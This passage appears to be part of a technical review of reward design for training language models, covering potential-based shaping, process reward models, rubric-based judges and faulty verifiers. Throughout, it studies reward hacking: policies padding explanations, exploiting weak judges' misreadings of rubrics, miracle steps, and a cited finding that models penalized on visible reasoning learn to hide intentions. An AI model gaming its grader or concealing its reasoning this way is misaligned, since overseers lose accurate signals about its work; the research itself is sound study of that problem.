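Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can change it in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

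The guarantee requires the potential to be zero wherever an attempt stops, including when it runs out of time. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every attempt, so it cannot affect which one is best, but the final potential depends on how the attempt ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the ending with no reward scores higher, by 1,000 to 110.

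The shaping term must also use the same discount as the task. It is simplest to keep the potential fixed during training, as *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends for language models. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee extends to potentials that change over time, but the terms must still cancel, so the amount deducted on leaving a state must equal the amount credited on reaching it.

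For a language model writing a solution, the state is the problem and all the text so far. Each step creates a new state, so the policy never returns to an earlier one, but the potentials still cancel. In this invented example, the potential estimates the chance of success and starts at 0.5, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

| Solution | Potential after each step | Reward for each step | Total |
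|---|---|---|---|
| Two good steps, right answer | 0.7, 0.9, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The same with two restatements | 0.7, 0.9, 0.95, 0.95, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.05, 0, 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Two good steps, wrong answer | 0.7, 0.9, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, −0.9 | −0.5 |

The grader overrates the first restatement, but the policy loses the extra 0.05 at the end. Every total equals the outcome reward minus 0.5.

Shaping therefore changes when credit arrives but leaves the total the same, up to a constant. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with better estimates of each action's value.

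When GRPO compares whole-rollout totals, correct shaping changes no advantage, because it shifts every total by the same constant. Shaping can help only methods that give steps separate credit. *TACO* (2026), a training method for agents that use tools, rewards a change in potential but applies this reward to whole rollouts with GRPO's normalization. It therefore presents the shaping theorem as an argument for the reward's soundness and claims no guarantee for the full method.

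### Applying the guarantee to process rewards

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts this theory to policies trained on both answer checks and a PRM. The simpler of its two methods, a form of Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts a rollout's average PRM score from each of its step scores. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and −1 become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5.

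By their theorem, this leaves the best policy unchanged when there is no discounting. The three-page abstract gives no proof, but for whole rollouts the result holds because scores minus their own average always add up to zero, so the answer check alone decides each rollout's total. An earlier paper from the same group, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), proves that every valid GRM reward is equivalent to some potential-based one.

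The other method, ADOPS, adjusts the PRM's rewards only where they would change which policy is best. If a wrong solution's total reward would match or exceed that of the best correct one, ADOPS lowers it to just below that level. It also raises the totals of the other correct solutions to match the best one.

Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions, with each step labeled 1 or −1. For each question, they checked which solutions had the highest total reward. The table gives percentages of all solutions.

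| Reward | Wrong solutions in first place | Correct solutions not in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step labels | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

The 3.2% is a bigger problem than it sounds because it represents about 2,700 wrong solutions in first place, spread over 5,750 questions. The zeros for GRM follow from its arithmetic, so they confirm that the code works but provide little evidence about training. Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy with either method.

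Delta's result depends partly on the weights. In this test, a correct answer is worth 1, but the label of the first step can change the total by 2, so the label can outweigh the answer. Gao and colleagues gave correct answers a weight of 5 and used step scores between 0 and 1. With those weights, a wrong solution cannot score higher than a correct one under Delta.

GRM can also favor padding over a correct solution when training credits each step only with the rewards that come after it, as PURE and many other methods do. This happens because GRM's average depends on steps the policy has not yet written. Suppose the PRM wrongly gives −1 to the first two steps of a good solution. If the policy then writes one more step that scores −1 and gives the right answer, the average is −1, all the adjusted scores are zero, and the remaining reward is 1. If it instead adds eight empty steps that score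 1 and gives a wrong answer, the average is 0.6, each empty step gets 0.4, and the remaining reward is 3.2. Padding therefore gets more reward from the third step onward, although the full totals are 0 for the padded solution and 1 for the correct one. A true potential avoids this, because the remaining reward from any state is the outcome reward minus that state's potential, whatever the policy writes next.

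### Conditional reward modeling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, change what the grader estimates as well as the formula. Their conditional reward model (CRM) estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the one that ruins the solution, given that all earlier steps were sound. The estimated probability that the solution is still on track after step t is then

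S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Each step earns a reward of log(1 − h(t)), and these rewards add up to log S(T), where T is the last step. S(T) is the model's estimate of the probability that the whole solution reaches the right answer. CRM is trained to raise S(T) for solutions with correct answers, lower it for the others, and locate the step where a failed solution went wrong.

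Padding lowers the total reward under this formula unless the added steps are scored as certain to be harmless. Three steps that each have a 0.9 chance of being sound give S = 0.73 and a total of −0.32. Adding three restatements with the same chance lowers S to 0.53 and the total to −0.63. An empty sentence scored as certain to be harmless earns log 1 = 0, the highest possible reward. The formula does not rule out zero-step answers, so CRM's resistance to them depends on what it has learned.

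Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with log S(t) as the potential. The shaping guarantee does not carry over to their training because they leave the final potential at log S(T) instead of setting it to zero. If they set it to zero, every solution would earn the same total and the policy would have nothing to learn from. When they train without answer checks, the policy maximizes the grader's score, as with any other PRM. Adding answer checks does not restore the guarantee. If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward, a correct solution with S = 0.3 totals −0.20, which is less than the −0.11 for a wrong solution with S = 0.9.

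The case for CRM must therefore come from experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7B base model with several rewards and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the average scores across those benchmarks.

| Grader | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7% |
| Conventional PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

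CRM without answer checks did better than answer checks alone, which is a strong result for a learned grader. Some of the lead may be due to chance, since half the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems. On AIME 2024, adding answer checks to CRM lowered the score from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems.

Zhang and colleagues tested for hacking by tracking reward, accuracy, response length and repetition during training. With the conventional PRM, reward rose quickly while accuracy fell and the text became almost entirely repetitive. With CRM, accuracy kept improving and repetition stayed low. The accuracy curve is better evidence than the repetition score, which counts repeated word sequences and can miss a policy that repeats itself in near-synonyms, as Cheng and colleagues observed. A longer run with CRM could still fail, since PURE without answer checks also looked stable until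 step 270. Tiwari and colleagues searched for inputs that fool other PRMs, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this for CRM.

An ablation helps to locate where the resistance comes from. Taking the logarithm of a conventional PRM's scores did not prevent hacking, and responses became very short, as one would expect when every step costs something. CRM with the logarithm removed failed too. The benefit seems to require both the formula and the way CRM learns its estimates. (The accuracy table for this ablation deserves some caution. Two of the failed variants have identical scores on four of the six benchmarks, which is unlikely for separately trained models.)

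### What each formula leaves open

The table compares the formulas on the opening example. Each cell shows the reward from step scores alone, then the total after adding 1 for a correct answer. The first two solutions are correct, but the empty sentence is not.

| Formula | Three sound steps | With three restatements | One empty sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 / 3.7 | 5.4 / 6.4 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
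| Minimum (PURE) | 0.9 / 1.9 | 0.9 / 1.9 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Scores minus average (GRM) | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Conditional (CRM) | −0.32 / 0.68 | −0.63 / 0.37 | 0 / 0 |

PURE stops padding from raising the reward, and CRM makes padding lower it. CRM also lowers the reward for honest double-checking, unless the grader is certain that the check is sound. Without an answer check, neither formula prevents the empty-sentence shortcut, though CRM's training may. Under GRM, neither shortcut raises the total reward for a rollout, but GRM gives up the signal that makes PRMs attractive on hard problems. When every rollout in a group gets the wrong answer, all the totals are zero, so GRPO has no differences to learn from.

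GRM and ADOPS are meant to preserve the outcome reward's best policy, so they also inherit all the flaws of that reward, including its equal treatment of lucky guesses and derivations. In the test by Forbes and colleagues, the 44.8% of solutions counted as errors under summation were correct but did not rank first. Many of them may have ranked below another correct solution with better-rated steps. A developer who adopted a PRM because models reach right answers by bad reasoning would want some of these preferences for better-rated steps, which ADOPS is designed to remove.

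Faulty answer checks can also ruin a training run. One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments combined PURE with answer checks and doubled the process rewards. Training went well for 360 steps, but then long, highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and the policy collapsed within five updates. Preserving the best policy under the outcome reward would not have prevented this, because these responses earned the full outcome reward.

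## Rubrics and language-model judges

A PRM applies the same general standard to every problem, whereas a rubric can list criteria for one particular task.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic recipe. For each prompt, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, labeling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A cheaper model, the judge, then marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0). If criterion k has weight w_k and mark c_k, the reward is

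r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_nc_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n).

Here is an invented rubric for the missing-values task, with Gunjal and colleagues' weights for each label. One agent describes what it will do but never does it, and the other does the work without comment.

| Criterion | Weight | Describes only | Works silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills or drops the missing values (essential) | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains how to handle them (important) | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
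| Reports how many there are (optional) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids fitting on test data (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The judge has marked every criterion correctly, but the two agents earn the same reward because of the rubric's weights. If the judge also mistook the description for the work, the first agent would earn 1.0.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. The relative improvement over a judge with no rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on multiple-choice science questions. The multiple-choice result is more convincing, because GPT-4o-mini, the judge in training, also graded the HealthBench responses.

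Some of the benefit comes from the reference answer. In a separate HealthBench experiment, policies scored 23.9% when the training judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, 31.7% with a reference answer alone, and 35.9% with a rubric based on a reference answer.

### Rubrics against miracle steps

Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use rubrics to counter miracle steps, which are jumps to a correct result without a valid derivation. In one example, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and continues on the next line with the correct value, x = 73.

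A 4B model trained on answer checks wrote 680 solutions to 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed categories of faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and four PhD students reviewed the solutions and refined the categories. Of the 131 faults tabulated, 21 were miracle steps. The most common fault, with 34 cases, was ignoring a precondition, such as dividing by x without checking that it isn't zero.

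To find out where the answers came from, Yuan and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and kept its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. They suspect that the model had memorized many answers before this training. The evidence is thin, since 64 is a lot of guesses and the 83% figure is based on at most 21 cases.

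For training, Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem. The rubrics had to accept any valid method and require explicit links between steps. Gemini also scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and Yuan and colleagues trained a 4B grader, the Rubric Reward Model, to reproduce those scores. They then trained one policy on the grader's scores and another on answer checks.

Their main measure, Verified Pass@1024, is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, it was 26.7% (8 of 30 problems) for the policy trained on answer checks and 62.6% (about 19 problems) for the one trained on rubrics. The reported gaps between verified and ordinary Pass@1024 imply that the ordinary figure, which ignores the reasoning, was also higher for the rubric-trained policy, at 83.9% compared with 57.9%. The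 rubric-trained policy therefore found more correct answers as well as better derivations, though one success in 1,024 attempts is weak evidence of the quality of a typical attempt.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the grader's training data and verified the results, so the evaluation is not independent. Yuan and colleagues did compare its verdicts with those of human annotators on 859 solutions, and it accepted 9 of the 304 that the annotators considered faulty. With 1,024 attempts per problem, even rare mistakes can inflate the score. But eight of the nine came from the policy trained on answer checks, so these mistakes are unlikely to explain the other policy's lead.

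Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, a reduction of 71%, but this count covers only faults that the rubric could detect. Faulty solutions that received full marks from Gemini under the rubric were excluded on the grounds that a rubric reward could not have corrected them. A policy that had learned to satisfy the rubric without reasoning soundly would produce such solutions.

The rubric-trained policy also wrote longer solutions. Yuan and colleagues argue that this was not reward hacking, because longer solutions were less likely to be correct (a correlation of −0.24). This correlation does not rule out padding, because training would still favor longer solutions if they received higher rewards, whether or not they were correct.

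### Judges that misread the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested rubric rewards with judges not used in training. For medical questions and for science questions, they trained one 7B policy using GRPO with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same responses against the same rubrics, so any difference in reward came from the judges.

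On responses from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

To track hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

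| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the weak judge's new credits. Policies with 14B and 32B parameters showed a similar rise. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the strong judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. But a judge that makes random mistakes will give some wrong new credits even if the policy never learns to exploit it. Such mistakes may account for most of the steady rates under the strong judge, though they less easily explain the rise under the weak one.

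The weak judge still taught the medical policy something. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but their listed scores give 19%.)

They sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of exploit. One of their criteria requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The invented responses below show how each exploit could earn credit for this criterion.

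| Exploit | Share | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." |
| Implicit content counted as explicit | 34.6% | "Blood is thinner in pregnancy, so mild anemia is common." |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | "Pregnancy changes the volume and makeup of the blood." |

The grading prompt already included an instruction to accept a criterion only if the response met every part of it, so clearer instructions may not solve the first problem. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

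What a policy already writes partly determines how soon it exploits a judge's weakness. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus for one feature, such as certain words or self-praise. On instruction-following tasks, the policy began exploiting the favored words at step 116 but self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, the favored words had been slightly more common in good responses than in bad ones, while self-praise had been less common.

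In two of the eight runs, the policy never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how rarely those features appeared in its responses. A run without visible hacking is therefore weak evidence that the judge is sound.

### Rubrics that omit what matters

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse responses if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

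On a seven-point scale, the rubric-free judges rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness, and 1.02 points lower overall.

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other unwanted content. Responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria they met rose from 26% to 60%, but the rubric-free safety rating fell slightly.

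The instructions given to the rubric-free judges partly explain the size of the reversal. The judges had to rate conciseness and relevance, score a long response with several errors below a shorter, accurate one, and grade factual correctness by counting errors. A response three times as long would therefore lose marks even if the same proportion of its claims were wrong. The proportion of wrong claims was essentially unrelated to how many presence criteria a response met (a correlation of −0.01).

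On HealthBench questions, where the rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, the rubric-free judges preferred the original model in only 57% of the comparisons with a clear winner on both measures. This fits the explanation based on rubric weights, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by retraining a policy with different weights.

A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not remove it. In ratings by GPT-5.4, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31.

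A rubric can also contain a mistake. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence included no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that treated the missing trials as a probability of 0.0%. A response stating that number scored 100 out of 100, while one explaining that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

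Qin and colleagues then had another model read each rubric and try to exploit it. That model produced a response that violated the evidence but scored at least as high as an honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric. These rates also depend heavily on the model that identifies violations. Changing only that model's configuration raised the rate for one set of 45 rubrics from 33% to 76%.

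*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps before training. One agent writes a bad response that meets every criterion, another confirms that the defect is serious, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. All three run on the same language model. In the paper's example, a rubric checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the revision adds a check.

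After up to seven rounds of revision, the rubrics ranked the better of two existing responses higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one pass. Policies trained on the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the ranking test uses existing responses, so it does not measure how well the rubrics withstand a policy trained to exploit them. It is also harder for a rubric to list every possible error than to list required facts.

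Developers can add more general penalties, but OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing a model for what a judge sees in its reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions.

### Knowing when to stop

Having three frontier models mark every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that needs no judge. It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its instructions.

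At each checkpoint, they show the policy the rubric and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each response, once with the rubric in its instructions (ℓ_rubric) and once without it (ℓ_plain). The gap is the average over all responses of

Δ = ℓ_plain − ℓ_rubric.

For example, a response that averages −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it contributes −0.3 to the gap. The gap is normally negative because the policy generated the responses with the rubric. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to respond the same way without the rubric.

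This comparison is useful because the policy can follow a rubric well from the start. The untrained model earned a reward of 0.75 from the panel when given the medical rubrics, whereas the policy trained with the weak judge never got above 0.38 without them.

In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, both peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of each other, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. The gap can therefore show that a policy has stopped improving by the rubric's standard, even while the training reward is still rising. Using the gap to decide when to stop training brought a modest gain. In tests with three sizes of policy, stopping at the training reward's peak lost 0.45–1.81% of panel reward, compared with at most 0.13% when stopping at the gap's peak.

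The gap cannot identify which criteria the judge misreads. It also cannot reveal a bad rubric, because it measures progress toward meeting the rubric's criteria. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the rubric-free judges preferred the original model's responses.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found a similar peak with newer policies, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger outside judge. On medical questions, an 8B policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%.

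To counter this, they ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so a trick for satisfying one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. Every rollout in a group is scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the scores comparable for GRPO. With about half the criteria dropped, Claude's average score over steps 400–600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

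With dropout, the science policy peaked at 69.8%, compared with 67.5% without it, but still declined afterward. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better policy than training with dropout to step 400 or beyond.

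## Which verifier errors training exploits

The rubric experiments used a panel of stronger models to approximate the true reward, but those models also make mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the true reward of every rollout. The researchers introduced known faults into the verifier, trained a policy on each faulty version, and recorded both the true reward and the proxy reward.

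### A task with a computable true reward

A gate is an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that matches an AI agent's request to use a tool determines whether the gate allows or blocks the request. The policy receives the request, the rules and the decision, and has to explain the decision in two to four sentences. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the destination of the data and whether the data include credentials. The possible values combine into 124,416 contexts, few enough for a program to compute the gate's decision in every one.

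A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision regardless of the other features. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would become insufficient if any feature were removed. Suppose a gate's only rule blocks interns from sending credentials to a public website. When it blocks a request, the minimal sufficient reason is the combination of role, credentials and destination. When an administrator sends credentials to an internal address, the role and the destination are two separate minimal sufficient reasons, because either one alone is enough for the gate to allow the request.

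These reasons are the ground truth for grading an explanation. Its precision P is the share of the cited features that belong to any minimal sufficient reason. Its recall R is the share of one such reason that it cites, using whichever reason gives the highest value. The true reward combines them as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

less penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

Late in one training run, the policy explained a blocked request by citing eight features, only three of which determined the outcome. The explanation had a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so its F1 was about 0.55. A verifier that only checks whether the cited set is sufficient scored it 1.00, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added.

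The reward is exact about the gate but less exact about the text, because a pattern-matching program determines which features an explanation cites. Arunkumar and colleagues checked this program against a language model, not against human readers. The reward measures whether the cited features matter to the gate, not how the policy arrived at its explanation.

### Auditing the verifiers

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each faulty verifier's selection error, the probability that it ranks an explanation with lower true reward above one with higher true reward. Ties count as half an error. They generated six kinds of explanations for 60 contexts, including ones that cite a complete minimal reason, half of one, every feature or only irrelevant features.

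For example, an explanation that cites two of the three deciding features and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and a true reward of 0.80. The eight-feature explanation has a true reward of 0.55, but the sufficiency check gives it full marks and the shorter one a lower score, so the pair counts as an error.

| Verifier | Fault | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons | 0.504 |
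| Sufficiency | Does not penalize irrelevant features | 0.208 |
| Recall only | Measures recall but not precision | 0.132 |
| Noise, 5% / 15% / 30% | Randomly flips each feature between cited and not cited | 0.043 / 0.143 / 0.308 |
| Coarse features | Cannot tell related features apart, such as three facts about the data | 0.030 |
| Missing rule | Uses a gate with one rule deleted | 0.023 to 0.042 |

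The outcome-only verifier does no better than chance at telling a faithful explanation from a padded one, since both state the same decision. By contrast, deleting the most influential rule changes the gate's decision in 10% of contexts but barely affects how the verifier ranks explanations.

The audit also records the signed gap, the average of the proxy reward minus the true reward. A verifier is optimistic if this gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. The sufficiency, recall-only and outcome-only verifiers are all optimistic, while noise makes a verifier pessimistic.

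The sign of the gap can depend on which texts the audit uses. A seventh faulty verifier used Claude Haiku, a small language model, instead of the pattern-matching program to read the citations. It was slightly pessimistic on the audit texts, with a gap of −0.067, but optimistic on the policy's own explanations at the start of training, where it averaged 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731.

### What training did with each fault

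The policy was a 4B model that had already learned to write such explanations from examples. Arunkumar and colleagues trained it for 150 steps with a simplified form of GRPO, using groups of eight rollouts, then tested it on 96 held-out cases from gates it had not trained on. Before this training, its true reward on those cases was 0.731. Where a table cell has two numbers, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

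| Training verifier | Final true reward, held-out | Steps without a signal | Features cited in training, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 75 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Outcome only | 0.714 | 137 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.821 | 0 | 4.7 to 3.8 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
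| Noise, 30% | 0.641 | 0 | 5.1 to 4.5 |
| Coarse features | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 | 6.2 to 4.2, 4.0 to 5.4 |
| Missing rule | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.865 | 26 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

With the sufficiency verifier, the policy learned to pad its explanations with extra features. In the first of the two runs, the true reward on held-out cases fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the proxy reward on the same cases reached 0.940. On the training cases, the proxy reward had reached 1.000 by the last step. The policy also padded with the recall-only verifier, with a held-out proxy reward of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692. The explanations became shorter even as they cited more features, so monitoring only length would have missed the padding.

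An explanation that cites exactly one minimal reason also passes the sufficiency check. Training probably favors padding because a policy that cites nearly every feature can pass without identifying which ones matter.

The outcome-only verifier gave full marks to almost every rollout, so 137 of the 150 steps had no reward differences to learn from. Arunkumar and colleagues call this starvation. The true reward ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of its starting value. The task makes starvation especially likely because the prompt already contains the decision the verifier checks. In mathematics, the policy has to find the answer, so an outcome check usually keeps giving rollouts different scores for longer.

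Random noise weakened the training signal without giving the policy anything to exploit. With 5% noise, the policy still improved almost as much as with the exact verifier. The noise applies separately to each of ten features, so a 15% rate flips at least one feature in 80% of rollouts. With 15% or 30% noise, the policy ended up about as bad as the policies that had learned to pad.

The remaining faults did little harm because they mostly preserved the order of the rollouts. The missing-rule verifier scored explanations far too low, with scores ending at 0.619 and 0.458 during training, but both policies finished within the range of the exact runs. One of the two coarse-feature runs finished slightly below that range. Claude Haiku's overly high scores did not lead to hacking either, because its selection error was only 0.090.

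### Can the audit predict the damage?

Arunkumar and colleagues define a run's damage as the average final true reward of the exact runs (0.871) minus the run's own final true reward. Much of this damage is missed improvement. The first sufficiency run has damage of 0.204, but its true reward fell only 0.064 from the starting point. A policy that learned nothing would still have damage of 0.140.

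They fitted the damage in 13 runs with the formula

damage ≈ β × s × u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that produced an update. The slope β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so an optimistic verifier does 2.3 times as much damage for the same s and u. For the fit, they repeated the audit on the training gates, which changed some selection errors (outcome-only to 0.453, recall-only to 0.193). In the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula gives 0.207, very close to the observed 0.204. For outcome-only it gives 0.071, less than half of the observed 0.158.

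The steeper slope is easy to misread. These five runs had nearly the same selection error.

| Verifier | Selection error | Share of useful steps | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 55%, 66% | 0.204, 0.232 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 50% | 0.179 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | 100%, 100% | 0.193, 0.223 |

The optimistic and pessimistic verifiers caused about the same total damage. The optimistic ones have a steeper slope because their scores soon saturated, so the damage happened in roughly half as many updates. Fitting the listed damages to selection error alone reverses the order, with slopes of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. This reversal is largely due to the outcome-only run, which had the highest selection error but almost no training.

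The fit is also retrospective. Arunkumar and colleagues ran the second audit after these training runs and took u from the full runs, although they suggest that a short pilot could be used to estimate it. Predicting the results of new runs would be a better test of the formula.

### Repeating the experiment

Eight further configurations used training code rebuilt in a different software framework, with two models and several numerical settings. The sufficiency verifier overstated the true reward every time, by 0.14 to 0.24. The damage it did was positive in all ten comparisons with an exact run, and more than twice its standard error in seven of them. The number of cited features also rose relative to the exact runs.

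In these repeats, optimism did make a clear difference to total damage. With the setup closest to the original, the damage was 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs with sufficiency, 0.122 with recall-only, and 0.018 and 0.012 with 15% noise. The fitted slopes were 0.565 and 0.175, a ratio of 3.2. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.0 to 10.5, so the repeats support the direction of the difference but leave its size very uncertain.

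The amount of damage did not replicate. Sufficiency did 0.218 damage on average in the original runs, but between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeats. In the first repeat, the formula predicted damage of 0.311 for sufficiency and 0.389 for outcome-only, but the observed values were 0.084 and 0.033, so the formula also put the two in the wrong order. However, sufficiency always did more damage than a missing rule, in both the original runs and the repeats.

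Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller damage, including the number of trained parameters and arithmetic precision, but none accounted for it. The second model, Phi-3.5-mini, showed little hacking at first (0.017) but lost 0.087 after longer preparation on example explanations, which suggests that a policy may need some skill at the task before it can exploit the verifier.

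No policy had more than about 4B parameters. In the original experiment, the recall-only, outcome-only and Claude Haiku results each come from one run, as do two of the three noise levels. All the policies used essentially the same training recipe, and the results depend heavily on it. With an earlier version that did not limit the size of each update, 15% noise reduced the true reward to 0.083, and one run on the exact reward fell to 0.401.

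F1 can also favor padding on other tasks. On 80 cases from five real sets of access rules, the policy that had learned to pad scored the highest F1 of the six models tested (0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the policies trained on the exact reward). It cited nearly everything, which gave it a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. The differences in F1 are within the margin of error, but F1 alone would not have revealed the padding.

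### Random errors

Other work has found that training tolerates a good deal of verifier error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8B policy on short Python problems with three tests each and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they inverted every result for some groups of rollouts. Late in training, the policy averaged 0.890 without errors, 0.884 with 20% of groups inverted, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. The interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

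Training tolerates this kind of error well. Inverting every score in a group reverses every advantage, so rollout A's advantage of +1.34 in the missing-values example would become −1.34. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average is 0.8 × 1.34 − 0.2 × 1.34, or about 0.80, so training still moves in the right direction at 60% of the original strength. In general, an inversion rate of p multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2p, which stays positive until half the groups are inverted.

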